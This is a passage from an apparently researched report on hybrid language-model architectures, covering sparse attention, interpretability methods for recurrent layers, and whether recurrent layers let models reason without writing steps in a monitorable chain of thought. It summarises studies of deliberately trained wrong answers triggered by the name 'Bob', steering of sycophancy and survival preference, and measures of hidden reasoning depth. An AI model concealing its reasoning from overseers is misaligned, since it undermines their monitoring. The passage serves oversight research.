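The 512·N² term is the indexer's computation, and the last term is attention over the 2,048 selected tokens. At about a million tokens, the sparse layer needs 28.4 times less computation than full attention. The indexer accounts for 89% of what remains because it still compares every token with all earlier ones, so this kind of sparse attention is still quadratic. In this set-up, it can never reduce computation by more than a factor of 32, however long the text. Measured speedups were smaller, at 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for generating text.

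Lai and colleagues also ran a matched comparison of models with 109 billion parameters (6 billion active), each trained on 3 trillion tokens. They switched one model to sparse attention after a short warm-up and trained another with full attention for 2.6 trillion tokens before converting it.

| Test | Full attention | Sparse almost from the start | Converted to sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
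| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 32,000 tokens | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

After extra training on long texts, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, compared with 72.0 for full attention. It did worse than full attention at ranking and using retrieved documents (32.5 to 34.6), and Lai and colleagues say the remaining gap in long-context retrieval still needs to be fixed.

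These results are good, but many of the tests are the kind that didn't reveal the weaknesses of MiniMax's first hybrid. MMLU and BBH, for example, appear in both evaluations. M3 also has about four times as many parameters as the models in this comparison. By the standard MiniMax set in October 2025, M3 could still have an undiscovered weakness.

### Why a missed token is not a lost token

Sparse attention and recurrence both reduce how much a layer reads at each step, but they fail differently. Once a recurrent layer has overwritten the tenant's name, no later query to that layer can recover it. A sparse layer keeps the name in its cache and selects what to read anew at each step, so an indexer that misses the name while the model writes one word can still select it for the next.

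DSA, QSA and MiniMax's version of sparse attention still store the keys and values of every token, plus the index keys, so the memory needed for the cache grows with the length of the text, as it does under full attention. Keeping an ordinary cache also helped MiniMax, because it avoids the problems that recurrent states cause with stored prompts. Lai and colleagues chose a sparse form of softmax attention partly to reuse existing software and hardware.

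A sparse layer also closely resembles the full-attention layer it replaces. If it can select up to 2,048 tokens, it selects every token in a text of that length or shorter and so computes ordinary full attention. It differs only on longer texts, and at a million tokens it attends to about one token in 500.

DeepSeek's later models also shrink the stored record of keys and values. V4 alternates two kinds of layer. Compressed Sparse Attention merges the keys and values of every m tokens into one entry, using a learned weighted average. With m = 4, for example, a million tokens would leave 250,000 entries. An indexer then selects among these entries, and the layer also reads the most recent tokens uncompressed. Heavily Compressed Attention merges many more tokens into each entry and reads all the entries.

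V4 thus falls between the two routes. Like a recurrent layer, it can lose a detail permanently, because an average of several tokens doesn't preserve each one exactly. But the number of stored entries grows with the text, so page 2 and page 200 don't have to share the same space. V4.1 Flash saves more by sharing one set of entries across several layers. Some of its layers also reuse an earlier layer's selection.

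### The two routes merge

Other developers quickly took up DeepSeek's idea. Z.ai adopted DSA for *GLM-5* (2026), which had no recurrent layers, to lower the cost of training and use. Also in February 2026, MiniCPM-SALA combined Lightning Attention with sparse attention, and two better-known developers did something similar in August.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next keeps the company's pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, but all 12 attention layers now use sparse attention. Alibaba first trained these layers with full attention, then switched them to sparse attention during continued pre-training. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash has 34 layers of KDA, the recurrent layer from Kimi K3, and 11 sparse attention layers. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* calls it a "super hybrid" because both types of layer are efficient. According to Z.ai's documentation for *GLM-5.3-Flash*,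 the recurrent layers handle local dependencies and the sparse layers find relevant text farther away. GLM-5.3-Flash needs a third as much attention computation per head and layer as GLM-5.3, which has only sparse layers.

Moonshot made the same change in a model more than eight times as large. Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps K3's 69 KDA layers and replaces full attention with DSA in the other 24. DSA's indexer selects up to 2,048 positions for each query to attend to.

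| Model | Released | Recurrent layers | Full-attention layers | Sparse layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | Jan 2025 | 70 | 10 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | Oct 2025 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Jun 2026 | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Qwen3.5 | Feb 2026 | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Aug 2026 | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Aug 2026 | 34 | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 69 | 24 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nov 2026 (weights) | 69 | 0 | 24 |

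It is hard to tell whether the change made K3.1 Pro less capable. On Moonshot's internal test of long coding tasks, the model scored 61.2%, against about 56% for K3. But the company also used far more computation in the last stage of training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the extra computation could hide a loss caused by the new layers. A matched comparison at this size would be very expensive, and Moonshot has not published one.

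Tan and colleagues list the attention layers of eleven leading open-weight models as of 22 September 2026. Six, including K3, still use full attention in at least a few layers, which read every token uncompressed. Alibaba's largest model on the list, with 2.4 trillion parameters, uses it in a quarter of its layers. Five of the eleven contain recurrent layers. All eleven can look up stored entries from earlier text. Tan and colleagues conclude that designs are diversifying rather than converging on one type.

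### Absorption or removal

These changes could mean that developers are adding more efficient parts to the transformer, as they did earlier with mixtures of experts and compressed caches, or that they are gradually removing attention. Moonshot's models seem to fit the second reading well. Kimi K2.5 used full attention throughout in January 2026, K3 used it in a quarter of its layers in July, and K3.1 Pro used none by the autumn.

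The layer counts are evidence against a move away from attention. When Moonshot and Alibaba gave up their last full-attention layers, they replaced each one with a sparse layer and did not raise the share of recurrent layers. About a quarter of the layers in Kimi K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash can still look up individual tokens. These models no longer read every token at every step, but they show no move toward giving up the record of earlier tokens, which the end of attention would also require.

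Sparse attention may even make developers less likely to switch the quarter of the stack that still uses attention to recurrent layers. MiniMax's post describes the search for efficient attention as a race to save computation, which would have little point if computation were unlimited. On that view, developers remove attention layers because they take a lot of computation. A sparse layer takes much less, so developers have less reason to replace it than they had to replace full attention.

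The argument for removing attention layers is strongest on memory, because most sparse layers still store every token. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3-Flash's cache is slightly larger per layer than those of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that there is room for improvement. DeepSeek compresses the cache to save memory. If developers compress it further and further, or cap its size, attention layers will come to resemble recurrent ones, even if they are still called attention.

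If absorption is the right reading, the next flagships should keep roughly one sparse layer in four. Savings should come from indexers that need less compute and from sharing caches between layers, while the number of selected tokens should stay the same or rise as texts get longer. If removal is the right reading, there should be fewer sparse layers, the stored record should stop growing with the text, and some developer should eventually release a leading model with no attention layers. MiniMax has already tried and abandoned a purely linear model, and in the matched comparisons quality fell when little or no attention was left.

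The evidence up to December 2026 favours absorption, but partly because absorption is so hard to refute. Even a return to full attention, like MiniMax's in 2025, would fit it. Removal is easier to refute, and Alibaba may soon test it. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes the model as an early preview of Qwen4, as Qwen3-Next was for Qwen3.5. Qwen3.5 followed its preview after five months and kept the 3:1 ratio. The same interval would put Qwen4 in January 2027, and a clearly higher ratio would be the first sign in Alibaba's main line that recurrent layers are taking over token lookup.

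## Which interpretability methods work on hybrid models

In the newest hybrids, about a quarter of the layers use attention to look up individual tokens, and the rest carry a recurrent state. Both kinds of layer usually add their output to a residual stream. Whether an interpretability method works on such a model depends mostly on which of the three it reads: attention, the recurrent state or the residual stream.

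| Method | What it needs | On a hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, steering vectors, lenses, sparse autoencoders | The residual stream | Work as before, with new training for each model |
| Activation patching | Internal values that researchers can copy from one run to another | Works, and the recurrent state is one more thing to copy |
| Attention-pattern analysis | Softmax weights | Covers only the attention layers, unless researchers compute a substitute |
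| Circuit tracing | Sparse stand-ins for the feed-forward parts, and fixed attention weights | Needs engineering for the recurrent layers |
| Reading the recurrent state | A way to split the state into meaningful parts | Needs new ideas, though first attempts exist |

### Methods that read the residual stream

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal vector. If it also succeeds on new examples, the vector contains that information in an easily readable form.

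A steering vector is the average difference between a model's internal vectors for two sets of examples, such as factual and invented answers. Researchers add it to the residual stream while the model generates text, which pushes the model's behaviour toward one of the sets.

The logit lens applies the model's output step to the vector from an earlier layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens does the same, but first applies a correction that researchers train for each layer.

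A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label these entries, called features, by looking at the texts that activate them.

None of these methods uses attention weights, so they should work on models without attention. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) of the research group EleutherAI tested all but the last method on such models. They compared Mamba (2.8 billion parameters) and RWKV, another recurrent design, with transformers of similar size.

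The steering test covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and a preference for survival. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer trained on the same data. It had almost no effect on sycophancy in either model. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer and improved steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

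The hardest test was whether a probe can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned models on eleven tasks to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested them on hard questions that mentioned "Bob". The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard linear probe scored 0.76 on Mamba and 0.69 on the transformer. On two tasks, the probes did no better than guessing for either model. A detector that flagged unusual internal activity worked slightly less well on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84).

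Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, tested whether SAEs find the same features in Mamba and transformer models. They trained SAEs on every layer of a 130-million-parameter Mamba and of Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same training data. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with it over a million tokens. The correlation averaged 0.681, compared with 0.725 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed and less than 0.2 with a random dictionary. Switching to Mamba therefore changed the features only slightly more than retraining the same transformer did.

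Simple features, such as those for single words, matched better than features for broad themes. This was also true between the two transformers. The features that matter most for safety, such as one for deception, are probably complex, so the average may overstate how well they carry over.

These early studies left out hybrids, but Alibaba has since applied the same method to both kinds of model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of SAEs for three Qwen3 models, which are transformers, and four Qwen3.5 models, which are hybrids. Alibaba trained the SAEs for all layers in the same way. Unusually large vectors, which can disturb training, appeared most often in two of the transformers. Alibaba's two worked examples of steering with SAE features use Qwen3, so they don't show how well steering works on the hybrids.

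Interpretability methods may need more adaptation for Kimi K3, because its layers select from the outputs of earlier layers instead of reading an ordinary running sum of them. In a standard model, a steering vector added at layer 40 stays in the sum for all later layers. In K3, later layers could give it more or less weight, so researchers would have to check where to add it.

### Attention patterns and circuit tracing

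In attention-pattern analysis, researchers examine the softmax weights to see which earlier tokens a head draws on. In the contract example, the weights would show which page a head copied the tenant's name from.

Looking at attention heads shows only part of how information moves between tokens in a hybrid model. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, has an attention-head viewer on its *Qwen3.5-9B Base* page. The first eight heads it lists are all in full-attention layers, which make up only eight of the model's 32 layers.

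Researchers can compute a substitute for the other 24. In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the output for token t is also a weighted sum of earlier values. The weight of token i follows from the update rule:

w(t, i) = bᵢ · qₜᵀAₜAₜ₋₁ … Aᵢ₊₁kᵢ, where Aₛ = aₛ(I − bₛkₛkₛᵀ)

Each matrix Aₛ describes what remains of the earlier state after the update at token s. In the earlier contract example, the layer stored (1, 4) for the old tenant and then wrote (5, 10) under the same key. With a write strength of 0.5 and no decay, both tokens have a weight of 0.5, so the layer returned (3, 7). With a write strength of 1, the old tenant's weight is zero.

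These weights are harder to interpret than softmax weights because they can be negative and each one depends on everything the layer wrote between tokens i and t. Computing them for every pair of tokens also requires quadratic compute, which recurrent layers normally avoid, but this matters little for short prompts.

The position of a weight can also mislead researchers. Wang and colleagues looked for Mamba's version of the induction circuit, which lets a model continue a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B … A". In transformers, one head records which token came before each token, and another uses this record to find B. Mamba relied mainly on the state of layer 17. A short convolution, which blends a few neighbouring tokens before they enter the state, combined A and B. The algorithm was the same, but Mamba stored the pair one position late, at the token after B, so a researcher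 who looked only at B would have missed it.

Circuit tracing maps how features influence each other and the output. It replaces each feed-forward layer with a transcoder, which reproduces the layer's output from sparse features, and holds the attention weights fixed so that features influence each other linearly.

A recurrent layer also becomes linear in its values if researchers fix its queries, keys, decays and write strengths, so extending circuit tracing to hybrids is mainly an engineering task. However, the resulting map would leave more unexplained than a transformer's. Fixing attention weights already leaves out why a head read one token rather than another, and fixing the recurrent layer's quantities would also leave out why the layer kept one fact and overwrote another. Researchers have begun to extend circuit tracing to explain attention scores in transformers, and recurrent layers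 would need a similar extension.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* also requires pre-trained transcoders. Neuronpedia lists a set from August 2025 for Qwen3-4B, a transformer. For Qwen3.5-9B, it lists *Qwen-Scope*, which has no transcoders. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the open SAE collections and finds that *Qwen-Scope* covers only the residual stream. Gemma Scope 2, for Google's Gemma 3 models, also covers attention and feed-forward outputs and includes transcoders.

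### How researchers traced a lookup

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and measures how the output changes. If the answer changes to match the first run, the copied value carried the information that determined the answer. The method works on any architecture and has produced the most detailed account of how hybrids retrieve facts.

*Who Asks, Who Answers* gave models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. The main tests used Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters and Granite 4.0 models with 1 and 7 billion. In the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, attention layer 19 performs the lookup, and the three recurrent layers directly before it determine what it looks up.

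To show this, the researchers gave the model the same dictionary in two prompts, asking for the value of "banana" in the first and "ginger" in the second. They copied the output of the three recurrent layers at the final token from the first run into the second. The model then gave banana's value instead of ginger's in 99 of 100 cases. The success rate was 97% to 99% across three prompt formats. Copying only the recurrent states of these layers also worked in 99% of cases, while copying the output of any other group of recurrent layers never worked.

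An older kind of test, which removes a component and checks whether the model fails, would have led an auditor to conclude wrongly that the three layers didn't matter. When the researchers set the layers' output to zero, the share of layer 19's attention on the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every question correctly because later attention layers found the value.

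The mechanism also carried over between recurrent designs. Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2, whereas Qwen uses Gated DeltaNet. The researchers replaced the corresponding layers of the 7-billion-parameter Granite model with those from Qwen, using a linear map to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when they removed the Granite layers without replacing them. The reverse swap worked much less well, with 46% accuracy compared with 75% for the Qwen model with its own layers, cut off after layer 19. Still, the results suggest that researchers may not have to start again for every new type of recurrent layer.

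*The Key Handoff* examined questions that take two steps. If the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, the model has to find "Alice" before it can find the ball. The researchers tested twelve models from nine families, including transformers. They copied the final token's residual vector from one story into another to test what it carried. The stories were arranged so that the model would give Alice's location in the new story if the vector carried her name, and a different place if it carried a finished answer or a position in the list of facts.

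The vector mostly carried the name until it reached an attention layer, which converted the name into a place. In Nemotron-H, attention layers did 95% of this conversion, although they are only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens. Eight heads in one layer reproduced almost all of the vector's effect in Nemotron-H and about 70% of it in Granite. Tools that analyse individual heads can therefore still explain an important part of what a hybrid does, and there are far fewer heads to search than in a transformer.

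They don't explain all of it. The researchers also replaced the recurrent states after the last attention layer with states from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In Nemotron-H, this multiplied the odds of Alice's new location over her old one by 2.7 on average. The odds rose in all 200 stories, but the model's top answer usually stayed the same. Three other hybrids showed smaller effects, and three showed none. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 showed the effect, but the 12-billion-parameter model from which NVIDIA derived it did not. Researchers can't predict from the architecture alone whether a model will show the effect, so they have to test each one.

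### What the recurrent state contains

A recurrent layer's state is hard to read because it mixes information from many tokens. In a transformer, each entry in the KV cache comes from the vector of a single token, so an SAE that describes this vector also describes what later tokens can look up. A recurrent layer usually computes each write to its state from a few neighbouring tokens. It then fades that write, overwrites parts of it and adds thousands of others, so no single vector in the residual stream shows what is left.

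Barez and colleagues list basic questions that earlier work on transformers did not address, such as how states store information and how to trace cause and effect across updates.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what the recurrent states contribute. They let Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a context, deleted either the KV cache or the recurrent states, and then asked a question. The models kept 64% to 98% of their accuracy at retrieving exact items with only the KV cache, but retrieved none with only the recurrent states.

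Instructions showed the opposite pattern. After reading "Answer only in French", a model with only the recurrent states usually replied in French. Across languages, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy at using the requested language with only the recurrent states, but about 1% with only the KV cache. With only the cache, the model could still name French when asked which language it should use, but it answered in English. Personas also survived mainly in the recurrent states.

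Deleting half of a model's memory puts the model in a condition that never occurs in normal use, which could distort the results. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent states from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second.

This result is compatible with *Who Asks, Who Answers*, where copying a recurrent state changed which fact the model retrieved, because Afendulev and colleagues deleted only what the model had stored from the context. The model still processed the question normally, so its recurrent layers could build the query. The result is also consistent with the weak recall in *The Key Handoff*, which shifted the odds but seldom changed the top answer. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found a related division in Qwen3.5. Removing attention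 hurt the model's answers to questions about a text more than removing the recurrent layers did, but hurt its prediction of ordinary text less.

This division matters for safety because developers often set a model's role and limits through instructions at the start of a conversation. If the recurrent state determines whether the model follows those instructions, attention patterns could show that the model can find an instruction but not whether it will follow it. A probe on the residual stream might detect the state's effect once the state influences the current token. However, the study tested languages and personas, not safety instructions, and both models were small.

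Early methods can change a model's recurrent state or decompose it. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues adapted steering vectors to recurrent states. They added the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English" to RWKV's state just before the answer, and the model told its story in French. Steering the state and the residual stream together had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because changing the residual stream already alters the state.

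*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) builds a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the state itself. An ordinary SAE's dictionary entries are vectors, but a Gated DeltaNet layer writes the outer product of a key and a value to its state. The entries in *WriteSAE* are also outer products, so one entry can stand in for one write. This form also reduces the size of each entry from 16,384 numbers to 256.

The main test used Qwen3.5-0.8B. Young replaced what a head had written at one token with the best-matching dictionary entry, then compared the model's predictions with those it made when the write was deleted. The entry kept the predictions closer to the original than deletion did at 92.4% of 4,851 positions. This shows that the entries capture some of what the head wrote, but deletion is an easy baseline to beat. The same test on the 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 gave 88.1%.

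When Young applied the recipe to Qwen3.5-4B, the entry won only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The SAE had reconstructed the larger model's state more accurately than the smaller one's, so insufficient training doesn't explain the failure. Young suggests that accurate reconstruction stops being a good training goal in larger models, and that a new goal should reward entries that match individual writes. Also, fewer than 1% of dictionary entries closely matched an entry from a training run with a different random seed.

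Young could also steer the smaller model by writing chosen directions into its state. After this edit, some words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th appeared in every continuation, up from a third of them. Young believes this is the first reported steering of a recurrent cache, although Paulo and colleagues had already steered recurrent states in a simpler way. The same edit had no effect on Mamba-2. The state can be read in some cases, but no method yet does this reliably across models.

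### How quickly tools follow a release

Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, starting with its largest version, which has 397 billion parameters, according to the Hugging Face release notes *New Model additions*. The table shows how soon tools and studies followed for the smaller versions.

| Tool or study | Date | Months after release | Qwen3.5 sizes (billions) | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
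| Community SAE | Mar 2026 | 1 | 9 | Feed-forward output of one layer |
| *Qwen-Scope* | May 2026 | 3 | 2 to 35 | Residual stream, all layers |
| *WriteSAE* | May 2026 | 3 | Mainly 0.8 | Writes to the recurrent state |
| Afendulev and colleagues | Sep 2026 | 7 | 4 | KV cache and recurrent states |
| *Who Asks, Who Answers* | Nov 2026 | 9 | 0.8 to 35 | Layer outputs and recurrent states |

The community SAE in the first row is *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*. Familiar tools were available within three months, partly because the developer made them itself. Careful studies of what attention and recurrence each do took seven to nine months. By then, Alibaba had released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses sparse attention instead of full attention.

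The delay looks longer when measured from the preview model, Qwen3-Next. *Qwen-Scope* appeared eight months after the preview. The preview gave five months of warning, and all the work in the table came after those five months.

Missing software support delayed researchers only briefly. *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, another community SAE, notes that the usual interpretability libraries did not yet support the model, so the SAE's creator recorded the model's internal vectors with the standard Hugging Face code. TransformerLens, a library for recording and editing a model's internal values, used to reimplement each model separately. Version 3.0 instead wraps the original code and supports 48 architectures, including Mamba. The library also has an adapter for Qwen3.5 that handles both attention and recurrent layers.

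### The gap between studied and deployed models

The largest hybrid in these studies is NVIDIA's Nemotron-H 47B, which *The Key Handoff* included in its test of recurrent states. Kimi K3 has about 60 times as many parameters. The largest Qwen3.5 model in the studies has 35 billion parameters, about an eleventh as many as the largest version of Qwen3.5. The gap is smaller when counting only the parameters used for each token. K3 uses 104 billion, about twice as many as Nemotron-H 47B, which uses all of its parameters.

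The size of an SAE depends more on the width of the model's residual stream than on the model's total number of parameters. K3's residual-stream vectors have 7,168 numbers and Qwen3.5-27B's have 5,120. If the dictionary grows in proportion, an SAE for one layer of K3 needs only about twice as many parameters as one for Qwen3.5-27B. Running K3 to collect the vectors is the greater obstacle, since few research groups have the 64 linked chips that Moonshot recommends.

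Most large hybrids also use a mixture of experts, which complicates patching whether or not a model is recurrent. Barez and colleagues point out that a change in one layer can cause later layers to select different experts. This makes it hard to separate the direct effect of the copied information from the effect of switching experts.

Larger hybrids may also work differently from the small ones researchers have studied. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, one group of recurrent layers could redirect the lookup in Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The 27-billion-parameter model required transplanting several groups together, which worked in 98% of cases. Transplanting several groups worked in 75% of cases in the 35-billion-parameter model, which uses a mixture of experts. Removing those groups left accuracy at 100% in the 27-billion-parameter model but cut it to 34% in the 35-billion-parameter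 model.

The evidence for SAEs on the residual stream is more encouraging, because Alibaba used the same recipe for hybrids from 2 to 35 billion parameters. For recurrent states, a failure has already appeared between 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. A safety team examining K3 today could reasonably start with probes and SAEs, but it would have to check any account of the recurrent layers on K3 itself.

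## Whether recurrent layers allow more hidden reasoning

Until researchers can read recurrent states reliably, anyone overseeing a hybrid has to rely more on its chain of thought. The chain of thought is most useful when the model can't solve hard problems without writing down the steps, and Korbak and colleagues argue that this is true of transformers. Recurrent layers give information another route from token to token, so they might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

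### Why a transformer has to write things down

If a model with 60 layers can do one step of a calculation per layer, it needs four passes to finish a 200-step calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before. The model must write down its result after each pass before it can continue, so it writes down at least three intermediate results.

The KV cache keeps internal results from earlier tokens, but Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that a result from layer 30 is available only to the layers above it. A token also carries much less information than an internal vector. It carries at most 18 bits with a vocabulary of 262,144, while a vector of 7,168 16-bit numbers holds about 115,000.

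Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity of thinking out loud from a propensity to do so. A model may also write down steps it could have done silently, which helps a monitor, but further training can remove this habit. The necessity lasts until the architecture changes. However, it protects only against harms that require long reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms do.

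### How to measure hidden depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind make the argument precise using circuits. A circuit breaks a calculation into simple operations, each on at most two numbers, and its depth is the number of operations on the longest path from an input to an output. Adding eight numbers one after another has a depth of seven, but adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums, and so on, reduces the depth to three.

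The depth of a neural network is the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table could replace any network. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points that people can read. The user of the measure marks these points, which are normally the tokens.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah derive bounds for several designs. In these bounds, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of the internal vectors and C the number of hidden reasoning steps. The O notation omits constant factors.

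| Design | Bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer | O(L(log T + log D)) |
| General recurrent network | O((L + T) log D) |
| Latent chain of thought | O(LC(log T + log D)) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between sessions | None |

A transformer layer mostly computes sums, over the D entries of a vector and over the T tokens that attention reads. The depth of a sum grows with the logarithm of the number of terms, so longer texts add little depth. For Gemma 3 27B, Google's open-weight transformer, the bound on depth is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T. At the model's maximum text length, this comes to 11,662, of which 340 comes from the length of the text.

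In a recurrent network, a hidden path can also run sideways, from one token's state to the next within the same layer. It can go up at most L times and sideways at most T times, so it has at most L + T steps. For a model with 60 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of about a million tokens, the transformer formula gives 1,980 and the recurrent one gives 13.6 million, ignoring constants.

The recurrent bound is only an upper limit, and it assumes each update has to wait for the previous one. The second figure would be alarming if it applied to Kimi K3.

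### Linear and nonlinear recurrence

The recurrent layers in the deployed hybrids, from Mamba to KDA, all have updates of the form

Sₜ = AₜSₜ₋₁ + Bₜ

where Aₜ and Bₜ depend on the layer's input but not on its state. Two such updates combine into one of the same form:

S₂ = (A₂A₁)S₀ + (A₂B₁ + B₂)

If the state is a single number, halving it and adding 4, then halving the result and adding 6, is the same as taking a quarter of the original state and adding 8. A circuit can combine the two updates this way without knowing the state. If it keeps combining updates in pairs, as the original Mamba's parallel scan does, it covers a million tokens in 20 rounds. The server may still run the updates one at a time when it generates text, but this doesn't change the depth of the function it computes.

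The depth each round adds depends on Aₜ. In Mamba-2, Aₜ is a single number, so a round takes one multiplication and one addition, and 20 rounds come to about 40 levels. In Gated DeltaNet and KDA, Aₜ is a matrix. Multiplying two 128-by-128 matrices takes one level for the products and seven for the sums, so 20 rounds come to roughly 160 levels. Both estimates are rough, but far below a million.

In practice, a nonlinear recurrence, such as hₜ = tanh(Whₜ₋₁ + xₜ), has to run one step at a time, because two steps don't simplify into one step of the same kind. A circuit could get around this by tabulating the state that follows each possible state and combining the tables in pairs, but the tables would be too large. A state of only 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, and one KDA head stores 262,144 bits at 16 bits per number.

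Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove versions of this difference in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*. Their baseline is a circuit whose depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length, which is enough to simulate a transformer. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, linear recurrence multiplies the parallel running time by about 3. Nonlinear recurrence probably multiplies it by 16 to 20 if the numbers in the state have limited precision. With higher precision, the running time grows faster than any fixed power of the logarithm. The results for nonlinear networks rest on standard but unproven assumptions in complexity theory.

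The experiments fit the theory. Only nonlinear recurrent networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. Nonlinear recurrent networks and linear ones of the DeltaNet type both learned to multiply long chains of matrices, while transformers and Mamba did not.

DeltaNet layers can therefore do some serial work that a transformer could do only with written steps, but the details of the update matter. According to earlier research cited in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026), linear layers can't tell odd counts from even ones without the change of sign that Merrill and colleagues allowed in Olmo Hybrid.

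Large models have so far not used nonlinear recurrence because it is hard to train. *M²RNN* (2026) proposes a nonlinear network with a matrix-valued state for language modelling, but training it requires processing each text in order, in both the forward and backward passes. *ParaTTT* describes how DEER and ParaRNN avoid this. These methods start with a guess for all the states at once and correct it repeatedly. Each correction is a linear recurrence, which a GPU can compute in parallel.

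*ParaTTT* applies a related method to layers whose memory is a small neural network instead of a matrix. These layers are closely related to the delta rule, which amounts to training a linear memory by gradient descent. Developers could therefore reach nonlinear recurrence by improving the layers they already use. However, if a few corrections are enough to find all the states, a shallow calculation can reproduce what the network does, and the network isn't using much of its potential depth.

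### How deep Kimi K3 is

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at Redwood Research, checked specific architectures in November 2026. Their version of the measure differs from Google's mainly in what counts as readable. A token counts if the model learned its meaning from human-made text or similar material, and if nobody has since added unreadable outputs or directly trained the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change the measure, even if it garbles the chain of thought. Low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may not understand them.

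For a standard transformer with vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, they estimate a depth of about

L(4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. Four of the sums in each layer run over about d numbers: the one that produces the queries, keys and values, the one that combines the heads' outputs, and two in the feed-forward part. Attention adds up values from S tokens, and the 17 covers the smaller operations. With 60 layers, d = 8,192 and S = 2²⁰, the result is

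60 × (4 × 13 + 20 + 17) = 60 × 89 = 5,340

Doubling the length of the text adds 60 to the depth, or about 1%, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. These figures aren't comparable with Google's because Sheffield and colleagues allow more powerful operations. They put the depth of the small Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, while Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah at Google put it at 4,490.

In their appendix, Sheffield and colleagues treat recurrent layers much as the regrouping argument suggests. They put Mamba's depth only moderately above that of a comparable transformer. They say DeltaNet layers, including K3's KDA layers, add slightly more depth than Mamba's. They attribute K3's markedly greater depth per layer to its KDA layers.

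K3 has at most about twice the depth of a standard transformer with the same dimensions. With 93 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and a text of a million tokens, that transformer would have a depth of 8,277, and Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model above 17,000. A doubling is still considerable, because they estimate that depth grows by about 22% a year under ordinary scaling and so takes three to four years to double.

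Sheffield and colleagues consider K3 somewhat concerning, but probably less so than a model that reached the same depth by stacking more layers. The form of the update supports this view, because a layer's input fixes all the matrices in advance and the extra depth consists of multiplying and adding them. The state can't influence which update comes next, as an intermediate result in a real chain of reasoning would. Only the layers above can compute something different depending on what the state contains, and the number of layers is limited.

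The measure can also mislead. DeepSeek V4 Pro has no recurrent layers but gets a high value because each of its 61 layers performs two long series of normalisations, which together add about 12,200. Each series works on just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't do hidden reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard the high value as a flaw in their definition. K3's extra depth is harder to dismiss because its states are large and the model learns how to use them.

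### Designs that add much more depth

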